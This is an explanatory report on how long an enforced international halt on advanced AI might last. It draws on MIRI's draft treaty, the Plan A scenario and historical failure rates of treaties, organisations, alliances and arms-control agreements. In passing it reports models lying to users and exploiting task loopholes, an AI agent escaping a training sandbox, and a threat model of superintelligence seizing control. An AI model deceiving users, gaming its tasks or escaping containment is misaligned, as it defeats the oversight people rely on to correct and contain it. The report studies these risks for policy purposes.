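# How long would a halt on advanced AI last?

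## What a halt on advanced AI would be, and how its lifetime is measured

A halt on advanced AI is an enforced stop to the development of general-purpose AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Campaigners and researchers also call it a pause, a moratorium or a ban. Under most versions, people could keep using existing AI systems and companies could keep selling them. No such halt has ever been in force, but several plans for surviving advanced AI depend on one, and therefore on how long it would last.

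Developers train a general AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, which gradually adjusts the billions of numbers that determine the system's behaviour. The total number of operations is the *training compute*. Most proposed halts would cap this quantity because training a system at the *frontier* (the most capable systems that exist at a given time) takes thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies can design or make and which inspectors can count. Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, and inspectors cannot track this *algorithmic progress* by counting chips.

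Most advocates of a halt want to prevent superintelligence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, argue that an AI's behaviour comes from training rather than from goals written by hand, and that nobody can inspect the result well enough to predict what the system would do in a situation unlike its training. They say current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent this. They argue that a system with those faults and far more than human ability could permanently take control from humanity, and might well kill everyone. Making an AI's goals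 match what people intend is called the *alignment problem*. Scher and colleagues don't expect developers to solve it before somebody builds a superintelligence, so they want a halt to allow more time. They add that people who reject this argument might still want a halt for other reasons, such as avoiding mass unemployment or a destabilised military balance.

### Where things stand in December 2026

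Nobody enforces a general halt on advanced AI today, and the United States and China have not agreed to one. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the official texts reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that the summit produced no binding agreement on AI. In November, in Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military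 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side has explained how that would work. The agreement covers how AI is used and does not restrict its development.

Some of the companies have moved closer to the idea. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.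 In their statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026), Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

This is a proposal for gates, and a gate works as a halt only if nobody can meet the condition for opening it. If developers failed for twenty years to show adequate safeguards, and somebody enforced the limit, the result would in effect be a twenty-year halt. OpenAI says it unilaterally and temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it). Constantin quotes the company as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". The disadvantage of stopping while rivals carry on helps explain why most proposals want everyone to stop together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for legislation to slow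 the frontier's advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he treats the choice as one about how to build powerful AI as well as whether to, which also falls short of asking for a halt.

### Two forms a halt could take

A halt could rest on an agreement among states, or on one power strong enough to impose it on everybody.

The most detailed proposals are agreements, such as the fifteen-article draft that MIRI published in November 2025. The US and China would lead a coalition, and other countries would join it or come under pressure to. Members could not build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. They would cap training compute, restrict the research most likely to defeat the cap, and move large clusters of AI chips into facilities open to inspection. Existing AI and narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay available. According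 to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, at first just the US and China, would decide by unanimity, while a technical body tracked chips and updated definitions. Members could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military strikes. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would keep checking independently throughout, since the drafters assume that neither government will trust the other's word.

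The US and China do most of the frontier work on AI, but a halt limited to one or both of them can fail without anyone breaking a promise, because developers outside it can catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US and China stopped together, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures give a rough idea of how long such a halt would last, but they measure the time until someone else reaches the present frontier, which is some unknown distance short of superintelligence.

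The drafters acknowledge that a halt would have drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the US would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the enforcement system would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They suggest it might grow in stages, starting with joint promises about the uses of AI, followed by secure channels between officials, then notice of large training runs, and finally negotiated limits. The incident channel of September 2026 falls somewhere early in this sequence.

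Plan A is a different design. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, sets it out as a year-by-year scenario. It presents the plan as a recommendation and explicitly not as a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had done nothing, but they reach a deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the old ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that each side can audit. Development continues under a ceiling that both countries raise together until 2035, when they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. For five years they use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. They let development resume around 2040.

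The two designs would halt AI at different levels of capability. MIRI would stop before anyone builds AI able to automate AI research. Plan A would build such systems first and stop there, because it expects them to help greatly with alignment. A serious drawback is that if the agreement then collapsed, the race would restart from much closer to superintelligence. Plan A also considers a complete early stop, called Plan S. It is fairly sympathetic to this option but judges that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

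The alternative to an agreement is a *single controlling power*, meaning one state or body able to enforce a halt worldwide without anyone else's consent. A country with an overwhelming military lead might become one, and so might a world government, but none exists. The appeal for someone who wants a halt to last is that there is no partner who can leave. An agreement between rivals ends when it loses a *key party*, a state such as the US or China whose departure would by itself end the halt. But a halt enforced by a single power depends entirely on one regime, and on each of its successive leaders continuing to want it.

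In practice, the two forms can be hard to tell apart. Two states that hold every vote on the Executive Council and may bomb an outsider's data centre would look much like a single power to a small country. Plan A also moves toward a single power at its end. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account by a contributor, describes humans eventually giving AI systems they have come to trust the final say over things like nuclear weapons, partly so that a breakdown of the deal can no longer do much harm.

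### How long a halt would need to last

The most demanding answer comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these two premises, and they find four main ways to do it. Technical barriers might keep AI weak, or humanity might ban the research that would make it powerful. Powerful AI might have goals that give it no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do. They call survival through a ban a *cultural plateau*.

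In a cultural plateau, nobody has solved alignment or can control a superintelligence, and humanity survives only because a ban keeps anyone from building one. The ban therefore has to last as long as humanity hopes to, and Cappelen and colleagues take a few thousand years as their time frame. They conclude that the ban must be an equilibrium, an arrangement that no party gains by leaving, which is hard to design. A ban on everything past some level of ability has a vague boundary, and people will test it. A ban on all machine learning would have a clearer boundary but require giving up far more. A ban on artificial computation, the most radical version they discuss, might mean outlawing programming languages.

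They list three obstacles to starting a ban: the world doesn't agree that AI threatens its existence, governments and companies are strongly tempted by what AI can do for them, and each of them is in a race in which it would collect most of the gains and bear only part of the risk. Temptation and rivalry don't go away once a ban is signed, and agreement about the danger can fade, especially if the ban works and nothing terrible happens for forty years. One of their routes to a ban runs through AI accidents that frighten everybody into acting, but they acknowledge that no disaster that turned people against a technology has shaped its development for a thousand years. In another route, rulers ban AI to entrench their own position. Few people would call that outcome a success, but the motive might well be more durable than fear, and it would fit a single controlling power rather well.

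Most advocates ask for much less than a cultural plateau, because for them the halt is a bridge. It has to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, and then it can end. How long that takes is anyone's guess, and the guesses differ a great deal:

- Scher, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argued that plans to race ahead of China would leave only a couple of months for solving the safety problems, and that the world might need far more.
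- Plan A has five years of full halt, inside an agreement that must hold for eleven (2029 to 2040).
- MIRI's draft is meant to last as long as alignment takes, "potentially decades".
- A public statement of late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, asks for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, along with strong public support. It has no date in it.
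- The campaign group PauseAI likewise sets conditions and no end date, and accepts that if nobody can ever make such systems safe, nobody should ever train them.

Plan A's five years reflect pessimism about treaties more than optimism about alignment. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan rests on the belief that people can slow superintelligence but cannot stave it off. Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons to finish within a decade or two. The deal may fall apart, as nuclear arms deals have. Each side may have hidden some chips, about 1.5% of the total by the project's estimate, and a secret programme running on those might reach a decisive advantage in somewhat over a decade. Chips and methods keep improving, until a dangerous system fits on hardware that nobody can track. Every year without advanced AI is also another year of exposure to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and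 other dangers it might have helped prevent. But if those dangers were under control, the same writer would let the AIs working on alignment take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure. The five years are therefore a judgement about how long a halt can last, and someone who thought halts were sturdier should want a longer one.

### Five ways a halt can end

In *legal termination*, the rules themselves end, either because the parties repeal them or because their term runs out. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, entered into force on 5 February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026 (Ibrahim 2026, *From Treaty to Uncertainty*).

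The *exit of a key party* may leave the agreement legally in force for everyone else, but that makes little difference. If China withdrew from a halt and resumed training, hardly anyone would expect the US to keep holding back for the sake of the remaining signatories.

*Hollowing out* is slower and harder to date. Every state remains a member, but exemptions multiply, inspectors lose access, and governments stop punishing violations. It can also happen even if everyone complies fully. If a treaty caps training compute and methods improve, developers will eventually be able to build the systems it was meant to prevent without exceeding the cap. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their proposed limit to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time any agreement takes effect.

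A *breakout* is an advance by one party past the limit that the others still observe. An open breakout amounts to an exit. In a *secret breakout*, no party has formally withdrawn, and the others keep observing an agreement that no longer protects them. The damage depends on the *response window*, the time between the others discovering the breakout and its becoming decisive. Plan A estimates that a party cheating with a hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years. If that is right, the others have a decent chance of finding out in time. Better algorithms or more hidden chips would shorten the window.

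The last type is a *planned ending*, in which the parties lift the halt because it has served its purpose. MIRI and the AI Futures Project both hope for this ending, and it should not count as a breakdown. The other four endings are failures, though a scheduled expiry is a failure only if alignment is still unsolved when the halt runs out.

Someone has to decide whether a halt has met its purpose, and that may be the weakest part of the arrangement. A government that wants to leave the halt has a strong incentive to announce that the safety problem is solved. Altman and Brockman leave open who would judge a developer's safeguards. The 2025 statement sets a more demanding test, scientific consensus, but doesn't specify whose consensus counts or how to measure it. A planned ending based on thin evidence would be hard to distinguish from hollowing out, at least at the time.

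The endings also differ in their legal effect, which matters when learning from past cases. *Formal survival* means that the agreement or body still exists in law. *Effective survival* means that states still observe the restraint. The two usually go together, but SALT II, a nuclear treaty that the US and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, was an exception. It never entered into force, yet both sides largely observed its limits until 1986, according to an article in Just Security. Its lifetime was therefore about seven years if measured by behaviour, but zero if measured by legal status. Hollowing out and secret breakout produce the opposite mismatch, in which a treaty remains in force but no longer restrains anyone.

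Only effective survival prevents a superintelligence from being built, but treaty databases record formal survival because termination dates are easy to look up. A secret breakout may stay unknown for decades, or forever. Failure rates taken from legal records will therefore tend to underestimate effective failure, although SALT II is an exception.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose that a halt still in place on 1 January has a 2% chance of failing by 31 December. That chance is its *yearly failure rate*. Statisticians call it the *hazard* and write it *h*. The halt gets through one year with probability 0.98, through two with 0.98 × 0.98, and through thirty with 0.98 multiplied by itself thirty times, which comes to about 0.55. If the rate stays the same throughout, a convenient formula gives nearly the same answer for any number of years *t*:

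S(t) = exp(−ht)

Here S(t) is the *survival probability*, the chance that the halt is still in place after *t* years, and exp is the exponential function. (Strictly, the formula treats failure as something that can strike at any moment and not once a year. At 2% the difference is negligible. At 10% it is a percentage point or two.)

The median lifetime is the age by which the halt has an even chance of having failed. Setting S(t) to one half and solving for *t* gives ln 2/h, or about 0.69 divided by the rate, which is 35 years at 2% a year. The average lifetime is 1/h, or 50 years at the same rate. It is longer than the median because a few halts would last a very long time. People who hear "2% a year" tend to think of 50 years, but the halt has a 63% chance of failing by then.

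| Yearly failure rate | Median lifetime | Still in place after 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 95% | 86% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 35 years | 82% | 55% | 37% | 14% |
| 5% | 14 years | 61% | 22% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 7 years | 37% | 5% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

Over ten years, the difference between a rate of 0.5% and one of 2% is noticeable but not enormous. Over a century, a halt has a better-than-even chance of lasting at the lower rate and about a one-in-seven chance at the higher rate. Small disagreements about the rate therefore matter much more for MIRI's "decades" than for Plan A.

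One can also run the formula backwards, from the lifetime somebody wants to the highest rate that would allow it. For a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, exp(−50h) must equal 0.9. Taking logarithms, h is 0.105/50, or about 0.2% a year. That means one failure in roughly five hundred years of operation. The same calculation for the other lengths gives:

| Length needed | Example | Highest yearly rate for a 90% chance | For an even chance |
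|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Plan A's full halt | 2.1% | 14% |
| 11 years | Plan A's whole agreement | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| 30 years | MIRI's draft, if alignment takes three decades | 0.35% | 2.3% |
| 50 years | MIRI's draft, if it takes five | 0.21% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 years | The low end of a cultural plateau | 0.01% | 0.07% |

A cultural plateau is very different from everything else in the table. If a halt has a 2% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about two in a billion. Ordinary improvements in treaty design can't close a gap that large. In numerical terms, the equilibrium that Cappelen and colleagues demand requires the annual rate to fall close to zero and stay there.

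Verbal forecasts can also be converted into annual rates of collapse. Astral Codex Ten says an agreement left idle for fifty years would "probably" fall apart. If "probably" means more than half, the implied rate is above 1.4% a year. Plan A says, more vaguely, that a complete stop would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. If that means an even chance by the tenth year, the implied rate is about 7%. Both figures rest on guesses, not measurements, by people who worked on the same scenario. They differ by a factor of five but may be compatible, since the first is only a lower bound.

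A halt that serves as a bridge succeeds if alignment is solved before the halt fails. The chance of that depends on the hazard *h* and on *a*, the yearly chance that researchers solve alignment. If *a* is also constant, the chance that the solution comes first is a/(a + h). With *a* at 5% and *h* at 2%, it is 71%; if *h* rises to 5%, it falls to 50%. Nobody knows *a*, and it may be far from constant, but the formula makes the disagreement between the two designs easier to state. Plan A accepts more capable AI in the hope of raising *a*. MIRI considers that too dangerous, so it has to rely on keeping *h* low for a long time. Plan A itself says that a complete stop looks better the more stable one thinks a deal with China would be and the less help one expects from stronger AI.

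To estimate *h* from history, one takes a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble a halt in some relevant way, and divides the number of failures by the total number of years that all the cases were in place, including those that haven't ended. Suppose that four of ten agreements failed, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other six are still in force after 25 years each. Those six are *censored cases*, because their full lifetimes are known only to exceed 25 years. The ten agreements add up to 200 years with four failures, so the rate is 2% a year. Counting only the agreements that ended would give an average lifetime of 12.5 years and a rate of 8%, which is four times too high. Planned endings are treated like censored cases. If one of the four agreements had ended because its purpose was met, its years would stay in the total, but there would be only three failures and the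 rate would be 1.5%.

Very low failure rates are hard to establish this way. Even if no treaty had failed, the treaties would need to have lasted about 1,500 years in total to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.2% a year. Historians can reach that total only by pooling many treaties, including ones that are less and less like a halt on AI.

The formula also assumes that the rate never changes. For a halt on a technology, there is good reason to expect it to rise, since each year of progress in chips and methods makes cheating cheaper. It could instead fall with age, if fragile agreements break early and leave the sturdy ones, or if people get used to living without stronger AI. When the rate changes over time, the sum of the yearly rates replaces *ht*. A halt whose rate starts at 1% and climbs by a tenth of a percentage point each year has a 47% chance of lasting 30 years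 and a 17% chance of lasting 50. If the rate stayed at 1%, the chances would be 74% and 61%.

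## How long treaties and international organisations last

States set up permanent organisations to run many of their agreements. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 such organisations that began between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, no longer existed in 2015. It counted only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. MIRI's Executive Council would start with just the US and China, too few members to be included in the data.

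### How often organisations end

The 39% is the share of organisations that ended over two centuries, not a yearly rate, and many of the 218 endings weren't failures of cooperation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni coded how each organisation ended, using Correlates of War, a standard academic database, along with yearbooks and treaty collections. Successors formally replaced 61 organisations, as the United Nations did the League of Nations, and another 40 merged into others. Members dissolved 58 outright, stopped using 48, and let the founding treaties of four expire. The cause of the remaining seven endings is unknown.

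A halt would not have failed if a new inspectorate replaced the old one and the cap on training compute stayed in force, so the failure rate should exclude successions and mergers. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) excludes them, using a list of organisations very similar to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's. It counts 136 deaths among 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014, a yearly failure rate of 0.7%. Those figures imply a little under 20,000 organisation-years (one organisation existing for one year). Dividing Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 endings by that total gives roughly a bit over 1.1% a year, which is approximate because the two lists don't match exactly.

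The organisations that died had lasted 23 years on average. An annual death rate calculated from them alone would be 1/23, or 4.3%. That is far too high because it leaves out the 343 censored cases (organisations not observed to die), some of which were very old. Of the 24 organisations that states founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

The deaths of international organisations also cluster in time. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2020) compares calm periods with turbulent ones, and separates technical bodies, which handle matters such as postal services and scientific standards, from all others. The last column below uses the survival formula, −ln(1 − share) / years, to convert the share of organisations that ended in each period into a yearly rate. These shares include every kind of ending, even those where a successor took over.

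| Period | Technical bodies that ended | Other bodies that ended | Yearly rate for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | 11% | 46% | 6.2% |
| 1929–1938 | 29% | 24% | 2.7% |
| 1939–1949 | 16% | 38% | 4.3% |
| 1979–1988 | 4% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 1989–1998 | 9% | 18% | 2.0% |

Suppose a halt had to last thirty years, and two of its decades were like the 1980s and one like the 1940s. The yearly rates would add up to 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.43, which gives a 57% chance of survival, and three quarters of the risk would come from the one bad decade. So fifteen quiet years would not be much evidence of how a halt would fare in a crisis between great powers.

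Young organisations are the most likely to die. About a fifth of all deaths came within ten years of founding, and half within twenty. Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of the organisations less than ten years old died, compared with 5% in 1979–1988. Plan A's eleven-year agreement would be less than ten years old for nearly all of its term. Ageing itself may not make an organisation safer. The fragile ones may die first, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that old organisations also differ from young ones in other ways, such as the era in which they were founded.

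### What protects an organisation

To separate the effects of different features, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method borrowed from medical statistics. It assumes that an organisation of age *t* has a yearly risk of

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline risk at that age, each *x* is a feature such as having a security mandate, and each *b* is estimated from the data. A *b* of 0.58 multiplies the risk by exp(0.58), or about 1.8.

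That is in fact her figure for security organisations (alliances, collective security bodies, disarmament bodies) compared with economic ones. The difference holds only if organisations that merged or were succeeded by another count as surviving. If every ending counts, it is too small to distinguish from chance. The likely reason is that states replace a technical organisation when they want a better one, but drop a security organisation when they no longer want what it does. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an American-led pact against communism, for example, dissolved after the US and China drew closer in the 1970s. The stricter count is the right one for a halt, and it is less encouraging.

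Over the whole period, 28% of global organisations ended, compared with 41% of regional ones. In the model, European organisations are seven times as likely to end as global ones. But when successions and mergers are counted as survival, none of the regional differences is statistically significant, so worldwide membership may mostly protect an organisation from being reorganised. The number of members is a better predictor. On the strict count, each additional member is associated with a risk about 4% lower, though this is probably partly because successful organisations attract members. More members would not help a halt much if China left.

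Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also reports that organisations with broad functions last longer than narrow ones. The evidence is thin because it comes from general-purpose bodies, whose advantage is only marginally significant and disappears on the strict count. Her later close study of 1939–1949 and 1968–1978 found that neither a broad remit nor centralised powers clearly helped organisations survive. A large staff might help. Debre and Dijkstra, cited by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, found that organisations with large secretariats are less likely to die because they cope better with outside pressure.

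Technical bodies have the clearest advantage, with roughly half the risk of ending that economic ones face. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, still operates. States gain from sharing the same postal rules and have little to fight over. The technical body in MIRI's draft may not be as safe. An international conference founded in 1882 to standardise European rolling stock also looked technical, but armies moved by rail, so France and Germany fought for control of it. It was practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. Chip inspectors would be in a similar position, because the chips they counted would matter to military power.

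Strong enforcement powers also have a mixed record of keeping organisations alive. The European Commission for the Danube, which began in 1856, had its own ships, police and courts. It collected shipping tolls and could borrow money privately, which helped it survive the Austro-Prussian War and the Great Depression. These powers did not save it after Germany renounced the river commissions in November 1936 and then took control of the waterway. The Rhine commission, with similar powers, still exists, but the western Allies controlled the Rhine after 1945.

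### Agreements with and without the Senate

Many agreements have no organisation attached. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, *American Journal of International Law*) compares how long treaties and executive agreements last, using 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. Under American law, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A president can make an executive agreement alone or, much more often, under authority that Congress has already granted by ordinary legislation. Both bind the country equally under international law. The study used the State Department's annual list of agreements in force to determine when agreements ended.

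They don't. In Nyarko's model, a typical executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of breaking down by 2012, and a comparable treaty had a 15% chance. Converting these into yearly rates takes two steps. For the executive agreement, the chance of surviving thirty years is 0.5, so exp(−30h) = 0.5. Taking logarithms, 30h = 0.693, and h is 2.3% a year. The treaty survives with probability 0.85, so 30h = −ln 0.85 = 0.163, and h is 0.5%. (Just dividing 50% by thirty would give 1.7%, which is too low, because an agreement that has already ended can't end again.)

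These estimates are for a hypothetical defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan, chosen because that subject, country and president were each the most common in the data. Only 1% of defence agreements were treaties, so the 15% depends heavily on treaties about other subjects, such as extradition and taxation. In the raw data, 20% of all the agreements ended over 129,518 agreement-years, or about 1.2% a year. Since 95% of the agreements were executive agreements, this rate mainly reflects executive agreements on fairly routine business. It also counts planned endings as failures.

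Nyarko thinks a treaty signals commitment, because winning two thirds of the Senate is hard and a president won't bother for a promise of little importance. Treaties' advantage in durability was slightly larger among agreements made when the president had weak support in the Senate, which fits this explanation, though Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary. If the explanation is right, the choice of a treaty mostly reveals a commitment that already exists. A halt that won 67 senators would then deserve a lower estimated failure rate than one that rested on a president's signature, but mainly because the vote would be evidence of broad support, which can fade.

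### Why members rarely leave and organisations still die

International commitments look far more durable when measured by how often states leave treaties. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt examined the multilateral treaties in the United Nations' public register. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified 2,579 treaties 74,255 times and made only 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left while the others remained bound.

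The most common mistake in reading this evidence is to treat the rarity of exits as a measure of how long agreements last. Dividing the 572 exits by the 74,255 ratifications gives 0.8%, but that figure covers 65 years, not one. If the average ratification had been in force for 25 of those years, the yearly chance of a given member leaving a given treaty would be about 0.03%. At that rate, a halt with two key parties would lose one of them about once in 1,600 years, which is not a credible estimate.

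The exit figures count individual members leaving, while the death figures count whole organisations closing. Members usually close an organisation together, or stop turning up, and neither appears in the register as a unilateral exit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that only 7% of deaths followed a withdrawal. The denominators also differ. The average treaty in Schmidt's data has nearly 29 ratifications, so the chance that at least one member leaves can be much higher than the chance that any given member does. Schmidt counts 222 initial exits, which suggests that roughly one treaty in twelve had lost a member. Neither set of figures includes states that stop complying without sending a notice.

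Leaving a treaty does only modest damage to a state's later cooperation with the other members. Schmidt compared how often other states joined treaties to which the leaver already belonged, before and after it left. Over the seven years after the exit, states that had shared the abandoned treaty with the leaver ratified 7.9% fewer of these treaties than similar states that hadn't. When the abandoned treaty dealt with security or economics, the decline extended to treaties on unrelated subjects. An effect of this size would probably not deter a government that expected to gain a decisive lead in AI.

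Withdrawals from organisations are uncommon too. Writing for Good Authority, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions by the other members between 1914 and 2022. About half of the states that withdrew later returned, as did almost 80% of those suspended. Two thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate some change. Withdrawals are not becoming more frequent, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). However, the United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international institutions. Six of these meet the formal definition of an international organisation, and the US had never before left more than two in a year.

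A halt might not survive a member's temporary absence, because a country that leaves for two years may return with the kind of AI system the halt was meant to prevent. Absence does less harm to an organisation like UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which a country can leave for twenty years and rejoin to find much as before.

On average, a withdrawal doesn't kill the organisation, and even several withdrawals together have no clear effect. But in the year after a founding member announces that it is leaving, the risk of death is about five times higher. Sometimes the departure is only a symptom. Founding states left the Warsaw Pact before it ended, for example, but the end of the Cold War explains both. Organisations seemed safer after an economically powerful state left, but the estimate is so extreme that it almost certainly means no organisation in the sample happened to die in the following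 year. It therefore can't be used to measure how much protection a powerful state's departure gives. Of the 51 organisations that such states left, five eventually died.

Several of those were commodity organisations, which resemble a halt more closely than UNESCO does because their members held back production of something valuable while outsiders remained free to sell it. The International Tin Council tried to hold up the price of tin. The United States and Brazil, both founders, did not sign its renewed agreement in 1982. New technology cut demand, producers outside the council flooded the market, and the council ended in 1990. The International Bauxite Association collapsed after Australia, which had 30% of world production, announced its departure in 1991. Like both organisations, a compute cap would need the main producers as members, and like the tin council, it would be vulnerable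 to technical change that its members couldn't control.

An organisation may survive even when the restraint it imposes does not. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, after years of lobbying against its ban on commercial whaling, and was no longer bound by the ban. The commission carried on, arguably more united than before, so a dataset of organisations would count it as having survived. If China left an agreement to halt frontier AI in the same way, the halt would be over.

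### Why states end alliances early

Military alliances are closer to a halt in how much they demand of governments, because honouring one can mean going to war. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, examined 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 47 served their purpose or ran to their agreed end, 33 ended because a member lost its independence, 105 ended when a member violated them, and 75 ended when the allies renegotiated their main obligations. The other 44 are censored cases. One or both governments chose to end 59% of the 304 alliances early.

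The alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average, for a total of about 2,400 alliance-years. If we guess that the censored alliances, whose ends were not observed, averaged thirty years each, the total rises to about 3,700. The yearly rate is then 2.8% for violations alone, or 4.8% with renegotiations included. The higher figure may be fairer for a halt, because some renegotiations replaced a promise to defend an ally with a promise to consult it, and a cap on training compute would no longer limit anyone if it were weakened in the same way.

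Leeds and Savun argue that governments join alliances because the benefits exceed the costs, and leave when they no longer do. Four changes made an alliance more likely to end early: a member grew much stronger or weaker, its political system changed, the outside threat receded, or it found a new ally. Most of these could also happen during a halt, and the sense of threat is especially likely to fade if the halt works. Democracies were less likely to violate their alliances, but at most one of the two key parties to a halt would be a democracy.

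### Why the recorded rates are too low for a costly halt

States mostly sign treaties that commit them to what they already meant to do. Schmidt notes, citing Goldsmith and Posner, that some treaties just write down existing policy. A country with no whaling fleet loses nothing by promising not to hunt whales, and can keep the promise indefinitely. Political scientists call this selection bias, because the agreements that exist are not a representative sample of the ones that states might try to keep.

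A made-up example shows how much selection bias could matter. Suppose 90% of agreements require almost no sacrifice from their members and fail at 0.5% a year, while 10% require a large sacrifice and fail at 5%. The average rate among newly signed agreements is then just under 1%, and an analyst who applied it to one of the 10% would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about five. A halt on advanced AI would require a large sacrifice, because the US and China would be giving up something that both are spending heavily to get. Selection bias therefore makes the recorded failure rate lower than the true rate for a halt, perhaps much lower.

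Counting agreements that nobody acts on also overstates how long agreements last. Gray, whose research Eilstrup-Sangiovanni summarises, divides organisations into those that function, those that have died, and "zombies" that persist in name but do hardly anything. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency, and resumed its activities only in 2012. Correlates of War counts an inactive organisation as dead only after ten years without a meeting or other sign of life, so one that meets once a decade can stay on the list indefinitely. Data on alliances have the same problem. Kenya took no active part when its ally Ethiopia fought Somalia in 1977–78, but both governments reaffirmed their defence pact afterwards, and Leeds and Savun count it as continuing.

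A trade body can survive eighteen idle years, but a halt can't go dormant and recover, because its inspectors have to be in the data centres every month. If a quarter of the 343 surviving organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data were in fact dormant and were counted as ended, the number of endings would rise from 218 to about 304, and the yearly rate would go up by at least 40%. The quarter is only an illustration, but any correction for dormancy raises the rate.

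Nobody has measured how large the two corrections should be, but alliances offer a rough check. They require major commitments from their members, and a serious breach usually ends them. Their rate of 4.8% a year is a reasonable upper figure. Organisations of all kinds die outright at 0.7% a year, and the extra risk for security bodies raises the lower figure to about 1%. Nyarko's 0.5% for treaties is lower, but extradition and tax treaties require too little of a government to stand in for a halt. Based on this evidence, the estimate uses a range of 1% to 5% a year, with 2.5% as its middle value.

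## How arms control treaties have ended

Arms control treaties, unlike alliances, require governments to forgo weapons they could have built. A government that complies has to keep wondering whether its rival is doing the same. That makes these treaties the closest historical match to a halt on advanced AI, though there are very few of them.

Arms control treaties come in two kinds with very different records. *Rival limits* bind a few competing states and restrict weapons those states want. *Near-universal bans* bind almost every country, including many that never had the weapon and had no plans to get it. In the table, each agreement's life runs from the day it took effect until the day a key party left or stopped observing it. By that rule, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe ended in 2007, when Russia suspended it, although Russia didn't formally leave until 2023.

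| Agreement | Kind | Took effect | Ended | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (battleships, carriers) | Rival limit | Aug 1923 | Dec 1936 | 13.4 | Japan gave notice after failing to win an equal fleet |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Rival limit | Nov 1958 | Sept 1961 | 2.8 | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| ABM Treaty (missile defences) | Rival limit | Oct 1972 | June 2002 | 29.7 | The US left to build missile defences |
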